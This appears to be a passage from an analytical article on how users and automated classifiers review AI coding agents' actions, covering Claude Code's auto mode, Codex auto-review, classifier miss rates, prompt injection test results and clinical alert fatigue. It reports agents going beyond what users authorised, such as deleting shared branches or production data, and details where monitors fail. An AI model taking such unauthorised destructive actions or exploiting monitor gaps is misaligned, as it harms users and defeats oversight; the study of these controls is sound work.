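| Careful | 20 | 80% | 1.4% | 30 | 4 |
| Detects as little as Anthropic's testers | 20 | 13.6% | 2.8% | 30 | 17 |
| Refuses at random | 20 | 3% | 3% | 30 | 19 |

The refusal rate puts a ceiling on detection, since $H$ cannot exceed $0.03/p$. If 5% of proposed commands were harmful, users would catch at most 60% of them. But nobody knows $p$, and people also refuse harmless commands because they change their minds or prefer another approach.

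Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. Its experiment with planted commands is much better evidence of careless review than the approval rate. The rise from 93% to 97%, which means refusals fell by more than half, is equally hard to interpret. The agent may have improved, users may have become less careful, or the mix of users and commands may have changed.

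The contrast with plans is more informative, because it suggests that people will reject some kinds of request. Users know better than the agent what they want from a plan, but they need technical knowledge to judge what a shell command will do. Plans also come up less often than commands, and rejecting one before work starts wastes little. Many of the rejections may be requests for changes.

An answer that is hard to predict also carries more information. If users reject a share $r$ of requests, the average information in an answer, in bits, is

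$$-r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r).$$

This comes to 0.96 bits for plans, about five times the 0.19 bits for commands. A user who decided by tossing a coin would score a full bit, so a higher score doesn't mean the decisions are more valuable. The people who ask for plans may also be more careful than average, or have harder tasks.

The figures are still a reason to ask about the approach early and leave fewer questions for later. But a plan can't settle everything. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Someone could approve a plan to clean up old branches without noticing that ambiguity.

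### How users reduce the asking themselves

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. It reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. If those are also percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one broad enough to allow most dangerous commands.

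Sixty-two percent of users had chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that bypasses permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

Asking about everything therefore leaves many sessions with no review. Suppose a quarter of sessions bypass the prompts, users catch 13.6% of harmful commands in the rest, and harmful commands are equally common in both. Users then catch about 10% of harmful commands overall, before counting the commands that saved rules allow. Asking less often could catch more if it led some of the users who bypass the prompts to leave them on.

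*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, had a small model check each pending action, approve the routine 90% and send anything sensitive to a person over Slack. He dropped the project when Anthropic released auto mode, which does much the same job.

### Experienced users and the agent's own questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds.

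Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* emphasises that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. Both readings fit the data. Users who approve every step can correct the agent by refusing, but without those prompts they have to interrupt it, so interruptions should become more common even if users make fewer corrections overall.

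The comparison also involves different people. It covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the change may come from users finding the settings they prefer, since manual approval was the default. It also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks.

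To find out why work stopped, Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The table gives the most common reasons.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
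| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction, so the interruption rate is a poor measure of how many mistakes users catch. An interruption may also come too late to stop an irreversible action.

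When the agent stopped on its own, it did so almost half the time to offer a choice or clarify a request, and only 11% of the time to seek approval. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This pattern is consistent with an agent that asks when it is uncertain. But we can't tell from the records whether the questions were worth asking, and Anthropic acknowledges that some may have been unnecessary or badly timed.

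The study also looked at a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. Claude made these judgements too, and tended to report human involvement where there was none. It classed 0.8% of the actions as irreversible. If that figure is about right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would mean about eight reviews per 1,000 actions.

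### Automatic screening as a rule for escalation

Auto mode puts a classifier in the user's place for most decisions. According to Anthropic, it works in this order:

1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead. So do actions that the user's narrower rules allow. Auto mode ignores broad rules, such as one that allows every Python program.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can inspect and undo them through version control.
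3. A language model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it considers the same evidence again and reasons in words before deciding.
4. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user, the program stops.

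Auto mode is meant to block a few actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, even if the user asks for them. To run one, the user has to leave auto mode or type the command themselves.

This is selective escalation, but it differs from Horvitz's rule of asking whenever the probability lies between two thresholds. The user usually hears about an action only after the classifier has blocked something. If the classifier wrongly allows a command, the user isn't asked about it. The fallback to manual approval therefore lets the user reverse mistaken blocks and stop an agent that keeps trying, but not catch isolated misses.

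The two limits address different problems. If each sound action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, an agent would reach twenty mistaken blocks after about 5,000 checked actions, but three in a row only after about 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent keeps attempting something the classifier objects to, rightly or wrongly.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Leaving out the explanations keeps them from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and tool results, the classifier performed worse on Anthropic's tests. When the classifier received only the proposed actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

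#### The classifier's errors

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, where an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out private data.

| | Sound actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
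| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check makes the system much less disruptive but more than doubles how often it misses real overeager actions. If these rates applied to the invented coding agent, with its 20 harmful actions a day, using both checks would let through about 3.4 harmful actions and block four sound ones, for a loss of about 1,780. Using only the first check would let through 1.3 and block 83 sound ones, for a loss of about 2,330.

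That result depends on giving a mistaken block a penalty of 20. Anthropic says a mistaken block usually makes the agent retry once, so the penalty could be much lower, and below about 13 the first check alone would be better. If harmful actions were a tenth as common, the second check would be worthwhile at any penalty above about 1.3.

The 17% also comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set leaves out every overeager action that nobody noticed.

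In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes) without meaning that it could overwrite the project's history. Asking the user what they intended could reveal far more than checking the same command again. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions to fix this, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

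In later tests, the safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into coding sessions, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17% miss rate for agents that go too far while trying to help. Anthropic called auto mode an improvement for people who would otherwise skip the prompts, and arguably a step backwards for those who read each one carefully.

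### Serious harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session for how explicitly the user had asked for the action and for the severity of any harm, on a scale from 0 to 10 where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. At 7 or above, 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The gap appeared at every severity level tested.

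These sessions come from real work, so they usefully add to the experiment with testers. But as in PRAIM, users chose for themselves, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Manually approved sessions could therefore contain more serious harm even if both modes were equally safe.

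The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of 100,000 automatic ones, the reported rates would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful automatic ones. Auto mode comes out better overall only if its sessions were less than about 2.6 times as likely to be flagged as manual ones.

The grading could also favour auto mode. If the model that graded the sessions tended to miss the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it would overlook some of what the classifier let through. But auto mode sessions may contain more actions, because the agent runs for longer without stopping. A comparison per session would then understate how much safer each action was in auto mode.

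Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. At Gusto, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May included a block, which she presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier blocked 0.4% of sound actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never attempted anything dangerous. To learn whether the blocks were useful, Gusto would have to check what the agent was trying to do when it was blocked.

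### OpenAI's Codex and the review of finished code

OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act freely, and requests approval to go outside it. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent can answer these requests for the user. If the reviewer refuses, Codex must find a substantially safer approach or stop and ask the user.

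*Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how a third refusal ends the turn, a cut-off similar to Claude Code's. The user can also authorise one retry of a refused action. The reviewer agent then checks the action again, taking the authorisation into account. Unlike "don't ask again", this permission doesn't extend to later actions.

OpenAI reports that, in a sample of its internal use from March 2026, the reviewer agent approved 99.1% of requests to leave the sandbox. Including actions that stayed inside the sandbox, 99.93% of all actions went ahead. These figures imply that roughly 7% or 8% of actions needed a review. The reviewer refused 0.9% of the requests it checked, but only about seven in every 10,000 actions overall, so its refusal rate is over ten times higher when the calculation leaves out the actions it never had to check.

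These figures aren't comparable with Claude Code's 97%, which describes people's behavior. OpenAI tested its reviewer on requests that users had approved, so the 99.1% is how often the reviewer also approved them. If some users approved carelessly, the remaining 0.9% may include harmful commands that only the reviewer stopped.

Anthropic also commissioned a direct test of both products against hidden malicious instructions. The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with automatic review, and never against three Claude models in auto mode. Without screening, they succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex and 0.09% in Claude Code. Most of the difference therefore comes from the models, so the test is weak evidence about which reviewer is better.

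People can also review the finished code before it joins the main project. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* counted 230 agent pull requests that projects accepted in May and June 2026. A human had reviewed 55.7% of them overall, 38.7% of those from Codex, and 33.3% of those from Claude Code. The sample is small, and the count may miss people who read the code without leaving a formal review.

Anthropic's Claude Code team adjusts this kind of review to the risk of each change, according to a summary of the team's account in *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」* on the Japanese technology site @IT. A classifier assigns each change a level of risk. Low-risk changes, such as documentation, need no human approval if they pass the automatic checks, ordinary ones need one person's approval, and the riskiest need two. The team also tracks how often it has to reverse a change, to check that the time saved on reviews isn't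 lost on repairs.

Between June and September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. An exact doubling and a 40% fall would still mean 20% more reversals in total. The team was also improving its automatic checks, so the fall doesn't show what risk-based approval achieved by itself.

### Repeated alerts in medical clinics

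Medicine has a longer record of how people respond to repeated software alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The clinicians' software produced 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. Overriding an alert is the counterpart of approving an agent's command, because it lets the clinician continue, whereas accepting an alert usually means acting on it.

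The typical clinician accepted 19% of reminders and almost no drug alerts. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats of one the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. For each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, clinicians were 10% less likely to accept a reminder. At that rate, a clinician with 45% repeats would accept about a third fewer reminders than one with 25%. Acceptance also fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit.

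For drug alerts, the link with repetition was similar in size, but it could have been due to chance after the researchers adjusted for other factors. Acceptance of these alerts was already so low that it could not fall much further.

Ancker and colleagues distinguish two explanations of alert fatigue. Clinicians may have too much uninformative material to sort through, or they may stop responding to an alert because they have seen it so often. If the second explanation were right, acceptance should fall in the months after a new reminder appears. It fell for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and acceptance may have fallen because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out the second explanation, and an earlier study the paper cites found that responses to another kind of alert fell from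 about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

In the records, clinicians who overrode a drug alert the first time also overrode 99.9% of its repeats, so asking again almost never changed the decision. For reminders, the figure was 88%. A system could store an override for that patient and ask again only when something relevant changed, such as the dose. But the researchers didn't judge whether the overrides were correct, and a system that stored a mistaken one would repeat the mistake.

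Low acceptance may also cause repeats. A reminder is likely to come back at the next visit if the clinician ignores it, but may not if they act on it. Clinicians who accept few reminders would then receive more repeats.

Removing irrelevant alerts can lower the override rate even if people review the remaining alerts no more carefully. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it removed irrelevant alerts. If half of all alerts had been irrelevant and pharmacists had always overridden them, removing them would by itself explain the drop. Saved rules in Claude Code should lower its approval rate in the same way, because they remove prompts that users would have approved.

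Timing also matters. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. The reminders in the New York clinics usually appeared at that moment too, which could explain some of their low acceptance.

### Randomising the default

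Usage records can show which settings, users and outcomes tend to occur together. To find out whether a setting reduces harm, a company would have to decide at random who gets it first. Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages, starting with some subscription plans and leaving business customers until later. A company could instead choose the accounts for each stage at random.

People could still switch modes, so the fair comparison would be between everyone given the new default and everyone given the old one. Suppose 70% of sessions used auto mode under the new default and 30% under the old one, and serious harm occurred in 8 and 10 of every 100,000 sessions, respectively. If the default affects harm only by changing the mode people use, the difference of 2 per 100,000 would come from the 40% of sessions whose mode it changed, which implies a reduction of 5 per 100,000 in those sessions.

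If harm occurred in one session in 10,000 and auto mode halved that rate, such a trial would need about 470,000 sessions in each group to detect the difference reliably, even if everyone stayed in the assigned mode. If the groups' use of auto mode differed by only 40 percentage points, it would need about six times as many. Anthropic has already analysed samples of 500,000 sessions, so these numbers are achievable. Finding the harm would be harder, since the company would have to look for it in the same way in both groups, including in sessions that its safety systems never flagged.
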